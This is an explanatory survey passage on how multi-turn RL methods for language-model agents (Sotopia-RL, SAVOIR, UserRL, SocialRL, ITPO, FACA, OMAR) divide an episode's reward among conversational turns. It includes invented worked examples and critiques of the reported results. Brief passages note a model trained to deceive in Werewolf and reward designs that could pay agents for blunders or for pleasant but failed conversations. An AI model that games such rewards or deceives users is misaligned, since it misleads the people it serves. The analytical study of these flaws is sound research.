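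The filter in SOTOPIA-π keeps or discards an agent's whole side of a conversation, so the model learns a clumsy opening if the agent recovers and gets a good deal, and learns nothing from an excellent argument if the negotiation later fails. *SDPO* (2025) instead applies DPO to key segments of a conversation, arguing that single turns are too short to capture social strategy, while whole conversations bring in noise from turns that didn't matter. On SOTOPIA, models trained this way outperformed both GPT-4o and models trained with other forms of DPO. Sotopia-RL uses a still smaller unit and scores each utterance.

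### From one episode score to a reward for each utterance

Yu and colleagues start with episodes in which GPT-4o plays both characters. GPT-4o also acts as the judge and scores each agent on the finished episode. It then rereads the whole episode and rates how important each of the agent's utterances was for a given dimension. Under the guidelines, an utterance gets 0 for no impact, 1 or 2 for moderate impact, and 3 for significant impact.

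Ratings for goal completion follow extra rules. Normally only one utterance should get the top rating. An utterance that met with a negative or neutral response gets a lower rating, and once the agent has reached its goal, nothing it says can get more than 1. The rule about responses depends on what the counterpart said next, which a rater who had only the conversation up to that point would have to guess.

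Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rating becomes a contribution $\mathcal{A}_d(a_t, \tau)$, where $a_t$ is the utterance, $\tau$ the episode and $d$ the dimension. The contribution multiplies the episode score $G_d$:

$$r_{t,d} = G_d \cdot \mathcal{A}_d(a_t, \tau)$$

An important utterance in a successful conversation therefore gets a high reward, and an equally important one in a poor conversation gets less. Yu and colleagues do this for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, and combine the results:

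$$r_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{d=1}^{N} \gamma_d \cdot \frac{r_{t,d} - \min(r_{\cdot,d})}{\max(r_{\cdot,d}) - \min(r_{\cdot,d})}$$

$N$ is the number of dimensions, here three, and $\gamma_d$ is the weight of each dimension, set to 1 for all three. These weights are unrelated to the discount factor $\gamma$. The fraction rescales each dimension to between 0 and 1 so that a dimension with a wide range doesn't dominate. Yu and colleagues chose relationship and knowledge because they support the goal indirectly, and left out other dimensions as too specific to particular tasks.

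In this made-up episode, the buyer of the chair speaks four times and pays $82. The judge gives the buyer 8 for goal completion, 2 for relationship and 4 for knowledge. Each cell shows the importance rating, followed by the reward for that dimension before rescaling.

| Buyer's utterance (all numbers invented) | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the chair and learns of a repaired leg | 1 → 2.67 | 2 → 1.33 | 3 → 4.00 | 0.43 |
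| Offers $70 because of the leg and learns of a rival offer | 2 → 5.33 | 0 → 0.00 | 1 → 1.33 | 0.39 |
| Offers $82 in cash, which the seller accepts | 3 → 8.00 | 1 → 0.67 | 0 → 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Thanks the seller and admires the garden | 0 → 0.00 | 3 → 2.00 | 0 → 0.00 | 0.23 |

The last column assumes that the rewards in the dataset span the full scales: 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge, −5 to 5 for relationship. The opening question then gets 0.27 for the goal, 0.63 for the relationship and 0.40 for knowledge, which average 0.43. That is almost the same as the final offer gets, whereas the question would get only a third as much as the offer if only the goal counted. The similar scores seem reasonable in this case, because the question revealed the repaired leg, which the buyer used in bargaining.

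The range used for rescaling matters a good deal. Yu and colleagues define the minimum and maximum across the dataset. If they instead took them within one episode, the episode score would cancel out, for any positive $G_d$:

$$\frac{G_d \mathcal{A}_t - G_d \min \mathcal{A}}{G_d \max \mathcal{A} - G_d \min \mathcal{A}} = \frac{\mathcal{A}_t - \min \mathcal{A}}{\max \mathcal{A} - \min \mathcal{A}}$$

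If the ranges were taken within each conversation, the three bargaining utterances would get 0.33, 0.67 and 1 for the goal whether the buyer had scored 8 or 2, so the reward would no longer depend on whether the conversation had succeeded. With ranges taken across the dataset, the same utterances get 0.27, 0.53 and 0.80 at a goal score of 8, and 0.07, 0.13 and 0.20 at a goal score of 2.

The method is weaker in how it defines the ratings. Under the general instructions, raters judge how critical an utterance was, and explicitly not how good it was. A blunder that nearly ruins the sale would therefore get a high rating, and multiplying that rating by a positive goal score would reward the blunder. The rules for goal completion mostly prevent this because they override the general instructions and assign a low rating to an utterance that provokes a bad response.

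The relationship rules also give low ratings to utterances that do harm, but the relationship score can be negative, and multiplying by a negative score reverses the ranking. If a conversation ends with a relationship score of −3, an insult with a contribution of 0 gets a reward of 0, while a sincere apology with a contribution of 1 gets −3. This probably happens rarely. Even on the hard scenarios, a model that imitates GPT-4o averages about 2.5 for relationship, so few of GPT-4o's own conversations are likely to end in a quarrel. It could be a real problem with more hostile training data.

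### A reward model that doesn't see the ending

The labels depend on how each conversation ended, but during training the policy writes new utterances that nobody has answered yet. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the label from the history $s_t$ and the utterance $a_t$ alone. It minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_\psi(s_t, a_t) - r_t)^2\big]$$

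The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the target given the inputs, so a perfect reward model would output

$$R_\psi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t, a_t]$$

This is an average over the ways the conversation might continue after that utterance. CollabLLM estimates a similar average by simulating new continuations, whereas Sotopia-RL collects one continuation per utterance in advance and relies on the reward model to generalise across similar situations. Yu and colleagues describe the reward model as inferring hidden context, such as what the counterpart really wants. It can do so only as far as the history contains clues. If two counterparts with opposite goals would have said the same things so far, the model has to predict the average of the two outcomes.

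Because a reward model generalises to new replies, writing and scoring 16 candidates takes 32 model calls, whereas forward sampling at CollabLLM's settings would take 256. Sotopia-RL has to label its dataset first, but only once.

However, every continuation in the dataset comes from GPT-4o talking to itself. As in CollabLLM's offline versions, an utterance may therefore get credit for a follow-up that the smaller model couldn't produce. GPT-4o also writes the counterpart's responses, so the reward model learns what works on GPT-4o, which may not work on people.

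### Training the policy one reply at a time

The policy is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues first train it by behaviour cloning on GPT-4o's conversations, so that it can hold a coherent conversation in the required format. They then cut self-play conversations into situations, each consisting of a history and the agent's next utterance. For each history, the policy generates 16 alternative utterances. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy using these scores.

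The algorithm moves on to the next history without generating a counterpart's reply to any of these 16 utterances. The policy update is therefore single-turn, as in ordinary RLHF, with a discount factor of 0. Information about later turns reaches the policy only through the reward model, which learned to predict labels that GPT-4o produced after reading the complete episode. *One Model, All Roles*, a later project also tested in SOTOPIA, instead trains through multi-turn self-play and calculates advantages for both turns and tokens.

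GPT-4o rates which utterances in a conversation mattered most, but GRPO has to compare 16 possible utterances at the same point in a conversation. The dataset normally contains only one utterance for a given history, so the reward model has to learn this comparison from similar moments in other conversations. This mismatch helps explain some of the results below.

### Which way of sharing out the score works best?

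Yu and colleagues compared four ways of turning the goal completion score into rewards. Uniform attribution gives every utterance the full score. Singular attribution gives the full score to the most critical utterance and nothing to the rest. Scaled attribution divides the score among the utterances in proportion to their importance, so the rewards add up to the score. Direct attribution, which Sotopia-RL uses, multiplies the score by each utterance's contribution, so the rewards need not add up to the score. The table applies each method to the chair example and gives the hard-subset goal completion score of the model trained with it.

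| Attribution | Rewards in the chair example (invented) | Goal completion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 |
| Singular | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | 1.33, 2.67, 4.00, 0 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 2.67, 5.33, 8.00, 0 | 7.21 |

In these tests, each model talked with the behaviour-cloned model, and GPT-4o judged the conversations. The behaviour-cloned model, the starting point for training, scored 6.76. Only direct attribution improved on that score, and uniform attribution made the model much worse.

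The failure of uniform attribution is surprising in theory. If every utterance gets the final score, a perfect reward model would predict the average final score given the history and the utterance. That is the Q-function for GPT-4o's way of playing, which is a perfectly sensible thing to train on. The trouble is probably noise. Much of the final score depends on the scenario and on how the conversation has gone so far, and both are identical for all 16 candidates. The small part that depends on the candidate is hard to learn from one outcome per conversation. The reward model also makes 60 passes through its training data, which gives it ample opportunity to memorise outcomes. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation within the group, so even tiny, meaningless differences between candidates turn into full-sized advantages. (The appendix of the paper gives a different formula for uniform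 attribution, which splits the score equally. Each utterance in the example would then get 2, and utterances from short conversations would get more than those from long ones.)

Singular attribution can assign the entire score to a serious blunder, because its prompt calls for the utterance with the greatest impact, good or bad.

Yu and colleagues argue that direct attribution outperforms scaled attribution because it gives the labelling model more freedom. But according to their appendix, scaled rewards are the same ratings divided by their sum, so the labelling model has the same freedom under both methods. As the table shows, the two methods also give the same proportions within a conversation. Between conversations, however, scaled attribution gives each utterance less when many others were useful too. This seems a likelier reason for the difference in performance, since a good argument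 shouldn't lose value because the agent went on to make three more.

The ranking changed in a second test, where the behaviour-cloned model wrote several candidates for each turn and the reward model picked the best, with no further training of the policy. Scaled attribution came first with 7.20, followed by singular with 7.07, direct with 6.97 and uniform with 6.79. The full combination of three dimensions scored 6.85, barely above the 6.76 of the model without selection. Direct attribution should have won this test too if it produced a clearly better reward model. Its advantage appears only when the policy trains against that reward model, and a single test of each kind can't show why.

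### Do the labels need to see the ending?

The clearest experiment keeps the training procedure the same and changes only what the labelling model can read. When that model read the whole episode, the trained agent scored 7.81 on goal completion. When it labelled each utterance from the preceding conversation alone, the agent scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of behaviour cloning, so reinforcement learning gained nothing without hindsight. The reward model received only the history in both versions, so the difference must come from the labels. This supports taking later turns into account more strongly than CollabLLM's document comparison does, where looking ahead barely changed the quality of the final text.

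The labels appear fairly stable. Utterance ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had rank correlations above 0.7. Yu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's labels with the judgments of four human annotators and concluded that language models align well with people on this task. This agreement shows that the raters find the same utterances important, but it can't show that they are right, because none of them saw what would have happened if the agent had said something else.

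A finer rating scale didn't help. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 3-point ratings with 10-point ones, goal completion fell from 6.74 to 6.44. Both numbers are well below the main results, so this test evidently used a different setup.

### Does it help to reward more than the goal?

With direct attribution, training on the goal alone gave a goal completion score of 7.21, and combining goal, relationship and knowledge raised it to 7.81. Yu and colleagues argue that using several dimensions makes the reward model more robust, because the model can't rely as easily on superficial features that correlate with one of them. They also found that with the combined reward, goal completion rose more slowly but later training was more stable.

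Training on relationship alone gave a score of 7.24, as good as training on the goal, while training on knowledge or believability alone gave 6.93. So in this environment, getting along with the counterpart is a good way for an agent to achieve its goal. That may partly reflect the counterpart, which learned its social behavior from GPT-4o and probably responds more readily to friendliness than many people do.

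The benefit of combining the three dimensions is less robust than the headline figure suggests. Doubling the weight of any one of them lowered goal completion to between 7.05 and 7.41, erasing most or all of the gain over the goal-only reward. Adding believability as a fourth dimension with equal weight lowered it to 6.30, well below behaviour cloning, although believability had helped when used alone. The paper's main text nevertheless states that the choice of weights has little impact.

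There is no obvious reason why exactly equal weights should be so much better than slightly unequal ones. Results may vary a lot between training runs, and the equal-weight run may have been a lucky one. The reported significance tests compare paired conversations, so they don't measure this variation, which would require repeated training runs with the same weights. Across all 90 scenarios the differences are smaller, with scores of 8.57 for equal weights, 8.12 to 8.45 for unequal weights and 8.11 for the goal alone. Every combination of the three dimensions scores at least as high as the goal-only reward there, which makes it more likely that the extra dimensions help, though probably by less than the 0.6 points measured on the hard scenarios.

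## Deciding how much credit each turn gets

Sotopia-RL uses a language model to estimate how much each utterance mattered. Other ways to assign credit from an episode score range from giving every turn the same score to simulating how the conversation would have gone without a particular utterance. The methods differ mainly in where they get information about individual turns and how many resources they need to get it.

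### One conversation, four ways to share the credit

Suppose an agent wants to borrow a neighbour's van. It asks which day the neighbour doesn't need the van and learns that Sunday is free. It then jokes about the neighbour's driving, which annoys him. Finally it offers to take the van on Sunday and return it with a full tank, and he agrees. A judge gives the agent 8 out of 10.

The simplest method gives each of the three utterances a credit of 8. A discounted return with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the question 6.48, the joke 7.20 and the offer 8. Both methods reward the joke, and only averaging over many conversations would correct this mistake.

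Learning more from a single conversation requires some idea of how it would have gone otherwise. The table below gives average final scores for conversations that keep only some of the three utterances, along with the neighbour's responses to those, and then continue naturally.

| Utterances kept | Average final score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Question | 5 |
| Joke | 3 |
| Offer | 6 |
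| Question and joke | 4 |
| Question and offer | 9 |
| Joke and offer | 5 |
| All three | 8 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, uses all eight numbers. For utterance $i$ among $n$ utterances $N$, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the average score when the conversation keeps the subset $S$. This amounts to adding the utterances one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when $i$ joins. The question adds 1 if it joins before the offer and 3 if it joins after, so its value is 2. The joke always costs 1. The offer adds 2 without the question and 4 with it, so its value is 3.

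A perfect value network would use only the expected scores along the path the conversation took: 4 at the start, 5 after the question, 4 after the joke and 8 at the end. Each utterance's credit is the change in expected score from before it to after it.

| Utterance | Same score for all | Discounted return | Change in expected score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 8 | 6.48 | +1 | +2 |
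| Joke | 8 | 7.20 | −1 | −1 |
| Offer | 8 | 8.00 | +4 | +3 |

The last two columns both add up to 4, the difference between the final score and the expected score at the start. They give the question different amounts of credit because the Shapley value also counts how useful the question would be to an agent certain to make the offer. This may be a fairer way to divide the credit, but reinforcement learning needs each utterance's advantage. The change in expected score measures that advantage, apart from luck in the neighbour's response.

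### What Shapley values cost and what they add

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate Shapley values for an agent's utterances in SOTOPIA conversations. They keep a subset of the agent's utterances, delete the others together with the counterpart's responses, have two models continue the conversation from what remains, and score the result. They repeat the continuation and scoring so that each subset is scored twice. They then estimate the Shapley values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets, and train a reward model to predict these values for new utterances. The reward model's predictions serve as rewards for training the policy with GRPO, much as in Sotopia-RL.

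For $n$ utterances, the method samples $12n + 2$ subsets, up to 200. Eight utterances require 98 subsets and 196 simulated continuations, or about 25 per utterance, whereas CollabLLM's forward sampling uses three short ones. Feng and colleagues run these simulations only once, before reinforcement learning begins. They say the whole reward-model stage takes about 20 hours on two A100 GPUs.

Deleting utterances can produce conversations that make no sense. If the agent had apologised for its joke, some subsets would contain the apology without the joke. The simulated continuation would then be a reaction to an unexplained apology, but the regression would count it as evidence about the apology in the original conversation.

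The final step rescales the Shapley values to run from 0 to 10, which also discards much of the information in them. In a worked negotiation, Feng and colleagues rescale the values of four utterances from 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The best utterance always gets 10 and the worst gets 0, however well or badly the conversation went. The rescaled values no longer have a meaningful sum, although Feng and colleagues give the meaningful sum of Shapley values as a reason for using them. In the van example, the question, joke and offer would get 7.5, 0 and 10, and they'd get the same if every Shapley value were a tenth as large.

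The results favour SAVOIR. On the hard SOTOPIA scenarios with GPT-4o as the counterpart, it scored 7.18 for goal completion, compared with 6.68 for Feng and colleagues' own run of Sotopia-RL. Using simulated continuations without Shapley values gave 6.89. Using Shapley values without the continuations gave 6.96, but this variant is hard to interpret because, as described, it gives every subset of utterances the final episode score, and the formula would then give every utterance the same credit. Changing the weights of goal, relationship and knowledge also moved the full method's score by up to 0.20, about as much as either component added by itself.

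Five annotators compared the two reward models on 14 scenarios. They found SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 16%. This supports the claim that SAVOIR's credit looks reasonable to people, but as the van example suggests, the fairest division isn't necessarily the best training signal.

### When one score for the whole conversation is enough

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used eight environments to test methods that need much less computation. The tasks include booking travel around a user's preferences, changing a user's mind about a controversial claim, guessing what someone is thinking of, and finding the hidden rule behind a set of numbers. It trained models in five environments and used the other three only for testing. Language models play most of the users, but fixed rules decide the rewards, which the agent can receive at any turn as it makes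 progress.

Qian and colleagues separate two choices. One is how to score a whole conversation so that GRPO can compare it with others from the same starting point. They either add up the rewards or discount later ones:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

The other choice is how much credit to give each turn within a conversation. "Equalized" credit gives every turn the same amount. "Reward-to-go" gives each turn the discounted rewards from that point on. "Exponential mapping" maps each turn's own reward into the range from 0.5 to 1, so that a turn without a reward still gets some credit. Qian and colleagues also tried leaving the turn rewards unchanged, but training collapsed. A clarifying question earns no reward when the agent asks it, so using unchanged rewards discouraged the questions that made later success possible.

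| Credit within the conversation | Score for the conversation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equalized | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

With equalized credit, discounting raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Changing the credit within a conversation made a difference of at most 0.04, and neither of the more elaborate schemes beat equal credit. Travel bookings make up 471 of the 1,010 test tasks in the average and account for about half the benefit of discounting. On customer service, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with the plain sum.

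The gain from discounting seems more likely to come from breaking ties in favour of faster conversations. Qian and colleagues think discounting helps because it captures the value of the steps that lead up to a reward, but that can't be the whole explanation. With equalized credit, every turn in a conversation gets the same credit with or without discounting, so discounting changes only how conversations rank against each other. If one agent completes a booking at turn 4 and another at turn 10, the plain sum is 1 for both, and comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the scores are 0.73 and 0.39, so the faster conversation ranks higher.

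Supervised warm-up also helped a lot. Before reinforcement learning, Qian and colleagues trained the models to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. This more than doubled the final score on some tasks. Without it, the models levelled off early at a lower score. GRPO can only reinforce behavior that the model already sometimes produces, and before warm-up the 4-billion-parameter model rarely earned any reward after its second or third turn.

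Qian and colleagues also tested their best models with people in two of the guessing games. Both model sizes guessed the hidden entity in 78% of games with people, compared with 61% and 56% when GPT-4o played the user. People gave hints, while GPT-4o answered only yes, no or maybe. This shows that the trained models can use help from people, but Qian and colleagues didn't test the different reward schemes with people.

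### Rewarding every turn as it happens

SocialRL scores each utterance as the conversation proceeds and adds a score for the outcome at the end. Wang and colleagues use six dimensions for the turn scores:

| Dimension | What the reward model checks |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Whether the reply moves the agent towards its own goal, which is different from pleasing the counterpart |
| Strategic positioning | Whether the tactic fits, such as holding firm, softening or making a concrete offer |
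| Relational attunement | Whether the reply respects the counterpart's feelings and dignity |
| Persona consistency | Whether it suits the character's values and way of speaking |
| Contextual coherence | Whether it follows from the conversation without contradiction or repetition |
| Turn quality | Whether it is concise and natural, and neither stalls nor closes too early |

For each dimension, the reward model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that fit the current turn. The share of criteria the utterance passes is its score $r_{t,i}$. The complete reward at turn $t$ is

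$$\tilde R_t = 0.3 \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $T$ is the last turn. The weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and depend on the stage of the conversation. Early turns emphasise coherence, persona and rapport. In the middle, the emphasis moves to the goal and strategy, and near the end to closing the conversation without damaging the relationship. The reward model infers the stage from what has happened so far, since one negotiation may be almost over by turn 4 while another has barely started. No dimension can have more than half the weight. Wang and colleagues found that these changing weights worked better than fixed schedules, and their turn scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of 497 utterances.

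The turn scores were necessary in this setup. Against GPT-5.5, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model reached its goal in 52.5% of conversations. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 53.2%, and training on the full reward raised it to 63.3%.

This is surprising because SocialRL's turn scores don't depend on how the conversation ends, and in Sotopia-RL, labels written without seeing the ending were useless. But unlike Sotopia-RL, SocialRL trains on complete conversations and carries later rewards back to earlier turns, so a turn's score doesn't have to reflect everything that follows.

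Dense rewards also mean that an agent could earn almost as much from a pleasant conversation that achieves nothing as from one that succeeds. SocialRL gives the outcome a weight of 1 and the turn scores a weight of only 0.3, but the turn scores add up over a conversation. If an agent passes 70% of the criteria at every turn, it earns 0.21 per turn. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that succeeds and stops at turn 5 has a return of 1.76, while one that talks equally well for ten turns and fails has a return of 1.69. The criteria against stalling should discourage such conversations, and goal achievement did rise in testing, but a smaller weight on the turn scores would be safer for long conversations.

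### Learning turn rewards from outcomes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, a separate team from SocialRL's, avoid written criteria. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ only on how conversations ended, and compares it with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for turn $k$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{context})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid \text{context})}$$

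where $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the reply and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards, converted to a number between 0 and 1, predicts the outcome. The second model therefore comes to assign higher probability to text that tends to occur in successful conversations. A turn gets a high reward if $\pi_\phi$ finds its text much more likely than the frozen copy does. No one has to label any turns.

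Rewards for single tokens turned out to be erratic, with words such as "please" gaining and losing credit from one training step to the next. Adding them up over a turn removed much of this noise. The scale still drifted during training, so a normalised version turns the rewards into shares of the outcome $R$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}_k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{R}_j/\eta)}$$

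A low $\eta$ gives nearly everything to the best turn, and a high $\eta$ divides the outcome almost equally.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of assigning credit with the same 3-billion-parameter policy and a simulated user. The table shows results with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other conversations in a group as each conversation's baseline. The scores combine success at the task with a penalty for length.

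| Source of credit | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation score for every turn | 21.8 | 35.3 | 61.2 |
| Random split between turns | 24.0 | 33.5 | 60.8 |
| LLM judge | 22.6 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| Learned reward for each token | 21.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| ITPO | 26.1 | 39.1 | 63.5 |
| ITPO, normalised | 29.3 | 39.6 | 66.1 |

ITPO did best on all three tasks, but in mathematics much of the improvement came from brevity. Plain ITPO had the same accuracy as the whole-conversation score, 29.1%, and ranked higher because it wrote less than half as much. The normalised version raised accuracy to 32.5%. On documents, the score for similarity to the target text rose from 37.4 to 44.8, so the improvement there didn't come only from brevity.

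Normalising helped in eight of nine combinations of task and training algorithm. In Sotopia-RL, dividing a fixed total among the turns worked worse than letting the rewards add up to any amount. These results don't conflict, because normalisation fixes a problem that arises when the reward model keeps changing during training, as ITPO's does, whereas Sotopia-RL's labels stay the same throughout.

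Three experts also picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. The LLM judge in the training comparison was Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model, so a stronger judge might close the gap, but it would cost more to run on each conversation.

### Using the user's next message

A user's response often shows whether the last reply helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training signal called feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). With each message, the simulated user also outputs a private label for what it is doing. Confirming something, supplying requested information or ending the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counts as −1, and vague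 messages count as 0. The label applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message, including tool use.

FACA compares each reaction with those at the same point in other conversations about the same task. It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final outcome:

$$A_{k,q} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + 0.5\, A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q}$$

Here $k$ is the conversation and $q$ is the position within it. Suppose eight conversations reach their second user response, where six users confirm and two object. The reaction part adds 0.29 where the user confirmed and subtracts 0.87 where the user objected. It does so even if all eight conversations eventually fail, which would make GRPO's outcome advantage zero for all of them. In Zhao and colleagues' training, the conversations in a group all succeeded or all failed in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for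 the larger one.

On nine sets of customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one, with everything else equal. In these tasks, the agent talks with a simulated customer and has to leave a database in the correct state. Each figure averages three separate training runs, and FACA scored higher in every matched pair.

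Two tests show that the content and timing of the reactions matter. With the smaller model, assigning each reaction to the wrong stretch of conversation gave 33.9% in a single run, and randomising the reactions gave 32.7%. In the same experiment, training on outcomes alone gave 34.7% and FACA gave 39.4%.

The improvement is very uneven, however. The larger model's score rose from 26% to 84% on one set of telecom tasks and from 51% to 83% on the other, but its average across the remaining seven sets rose by only 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that telecom benefits because users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, which makes their reactions especially informative. But the reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so no telecom user's reaction served as a training signal. FACA may instead have taught the model habits that happen to suit telecom.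 In one example, the FACA model tried to operate the customer's phone itself, then recovered and handed control back to the customer, while the other model kept trying until it reached the error limit.

A negative reaction isn't always the agent's fault, since people change their minds for their own reasons. Real users also don't label their messages, so a deployed version would have to infer the labels from the text. Reaction credit, like SocialRL's turn scores, can also change which policy gets the most reward. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, because the intermediate terms then cancel when the rewards are added up. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FACA's rewards don't have this form, and they limit the weight to 0.5 to keep the actual outcome dominant.

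### Why credit for single turns sometimes fails to help

UserRL found little benefit from treating turns differently, while ITPO, FACA, SAVOIR and SocialRL all report gains from it. The most likely explanation is that UserRL's schemes add no information about which turns mattered. Reward-to-go assumes that turns closer to a reward deserve more credit. Exponential mapping gives every turn without a reward the same credit, so a useful question gets no more than a pointless one. UserRL concludes that such simple rules can mislead and calls for learned rewards.

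Other experiments fit this explanation. In the ITPO comparison, splitting credit for the outcome randomly among turns helped in mathematics but hurt slightly on the other two tasks. FACA lost its advantage when reactions were matched to the wrong turns. Varying the credit seems to help only if the variation reflects something about the turns.

UserRL's formula may also have put its turn-level schemes at a disadvantage. It subtracts the average score of whole conversations from the reward of a single turn:

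$$A_t = \frac{\tilde r_t - \mathrm{mean}(R_{\text{traj}})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{\text{traj}})}$$

Under exponential mapping $\tilde r_t$ is never below 0.5. If the average conversation scores 0.3, every turn has a positive advantage, even in conversations that achieved nothing. A comparison of turn rewards with other turn rewards, as in FACA, avoids this problem. (Taken literally, the formula wouldn't work for equalized credit either, because the same constant for all turns in all conversations would leave nothing to learn. The constant presumably stands for each conversation's own score.)

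The tasks also differ in when they give rewards. UserRL's environments often reward progress during the conversation, so its whole-conversation score already reflects more than the ending. In SOTOPIA, a judge scores the conversation only after it ends, so more depends on how credit is divided among the turns.

### Value networks, group averages and self-play

Once each turn has a reward, a developer still has to choose between PPO's value network and GRPO's group average as the baseline. Wang and colleagues argue in *SocialRL* that group averages produce noisier updates in long social conversations. They write the extra variance as

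$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2 \big(V(s_{m-1}) - \mu_0 D_m\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $U_m$ is the update direction that makes utterance $m$ more likely, and $V(s_{m-1})$ is the expected return before that utterance. The group baseline is $\mu_0 D_m$, the average reward per turn times the discounted number of turns left. If two conversations have expected returns of 0.9 and 0.1 at the same turn, a shared baseline of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both. Ordinary utterances in the more promising conversation then get undeserved credit, and those in the other get undeserved blame. These errors cancel out over many samples, but they make learning slower and less stable.

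A value network's errors add variance in the same way, so the argument favours PPO only if the network is more accurate than the group average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

With the same rewards and the same 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached the goal in 63.3% of conversations against GPT-5.5 and GRPO in 53.4%. Part of this gap may come from the particular form of GRPO used, which pools the rewards from all turns. Suppose ten turns earn 0.18 each and the outcome adds an average of 0.5 at the end. The average reward per turn is then 0.23. Without discounting, this is also the baseline for the last turn, where the expected return is 0.68, so even a mediocre final utterance gets a positive advantage. Comparing last turns only with other last turns would fix this without a value network.

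ITPO, by contrast, compares each turn with the same turn in other conversations, and its results show that a value network usually didn't help. With normalised rewards, PPO, which uses a value network, scored 23.4 in mathematics and 59.4 in medicine, while the two group-based methods scored 26.8 and 29.3 in mathematics and 66.1 and 68.7 in medicine. PPO was slightly ahead only on documents. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's lower scores to the difficulty of learning accurate values when users respond so unpredictably. A value network may also be more useful in SocialRL's longer conversations, but neither team tested that.

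Some settings have no suitable group. *One Model, All Roles* presents OMAR, a self-play method in which a single model plays every participant. At each turn, the model receives the shared conversation once for each role, along with that role's persona and goal. It writes all the utterances at the same time, and they are added to the history for the next turn. When the conversation ends, each participant gets its own reward, and the model learns from all of them. The utterances in a batch come from different roles in one conversation, such as a buyer and a seller, instead of several attempts at the same role. The average of their rewards is little help in judging how well either of them played, so OMAR uses PPO.

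Ordinary PPO treats the conversation as one long string of tokens, which makes the advantages very noisy. OMAR calculates them in two stages. It first treats each turn as a single step and carries the final reward back from turn to turn, which gives each turn an advantage. It then uses that advantage as the reward at the end of the turn and spreads it over the turn's tokens.

In 100 SOTOPIA conversations with the untrained model, the OMAR-trained model did moderately better than one trained with Sotopia-RL. But GPT-5 judged both the training and the test, which may have favoured OMAR. In Werewolf, a game where a hidden team tries to deceive the other players, training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

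In Werewolf, a single final reward can also credit nonsensical utterances by the winning team, because one team wins however badly everyone plays. OMAR therefore starts with supervised training on good conversations. GPT-5 also checks whether each utterance is reasonable and natural, and any that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero. The researchers stop training early if too many utterances fail. Training broke down without these measures.

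### Which method suits which conversation

After supervised warm-up, one score for the whole conversation is a sensible default for short tasks where a program can check success. It needs no extra model, and UserRL's more complicated rules did no better. Discounting later rewards helps if finishing sooner is better for the user. It is riskier in a negotiation, where an agent may need several turns to build trust.

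ITPO suits longer collaborative tasks with a reliable final score, since it learns to credit individual turns from outcomes alone. FACA makes more sense when users carry out the agent's suggestions and report back, provided their reactions can be read correctly from their messages.

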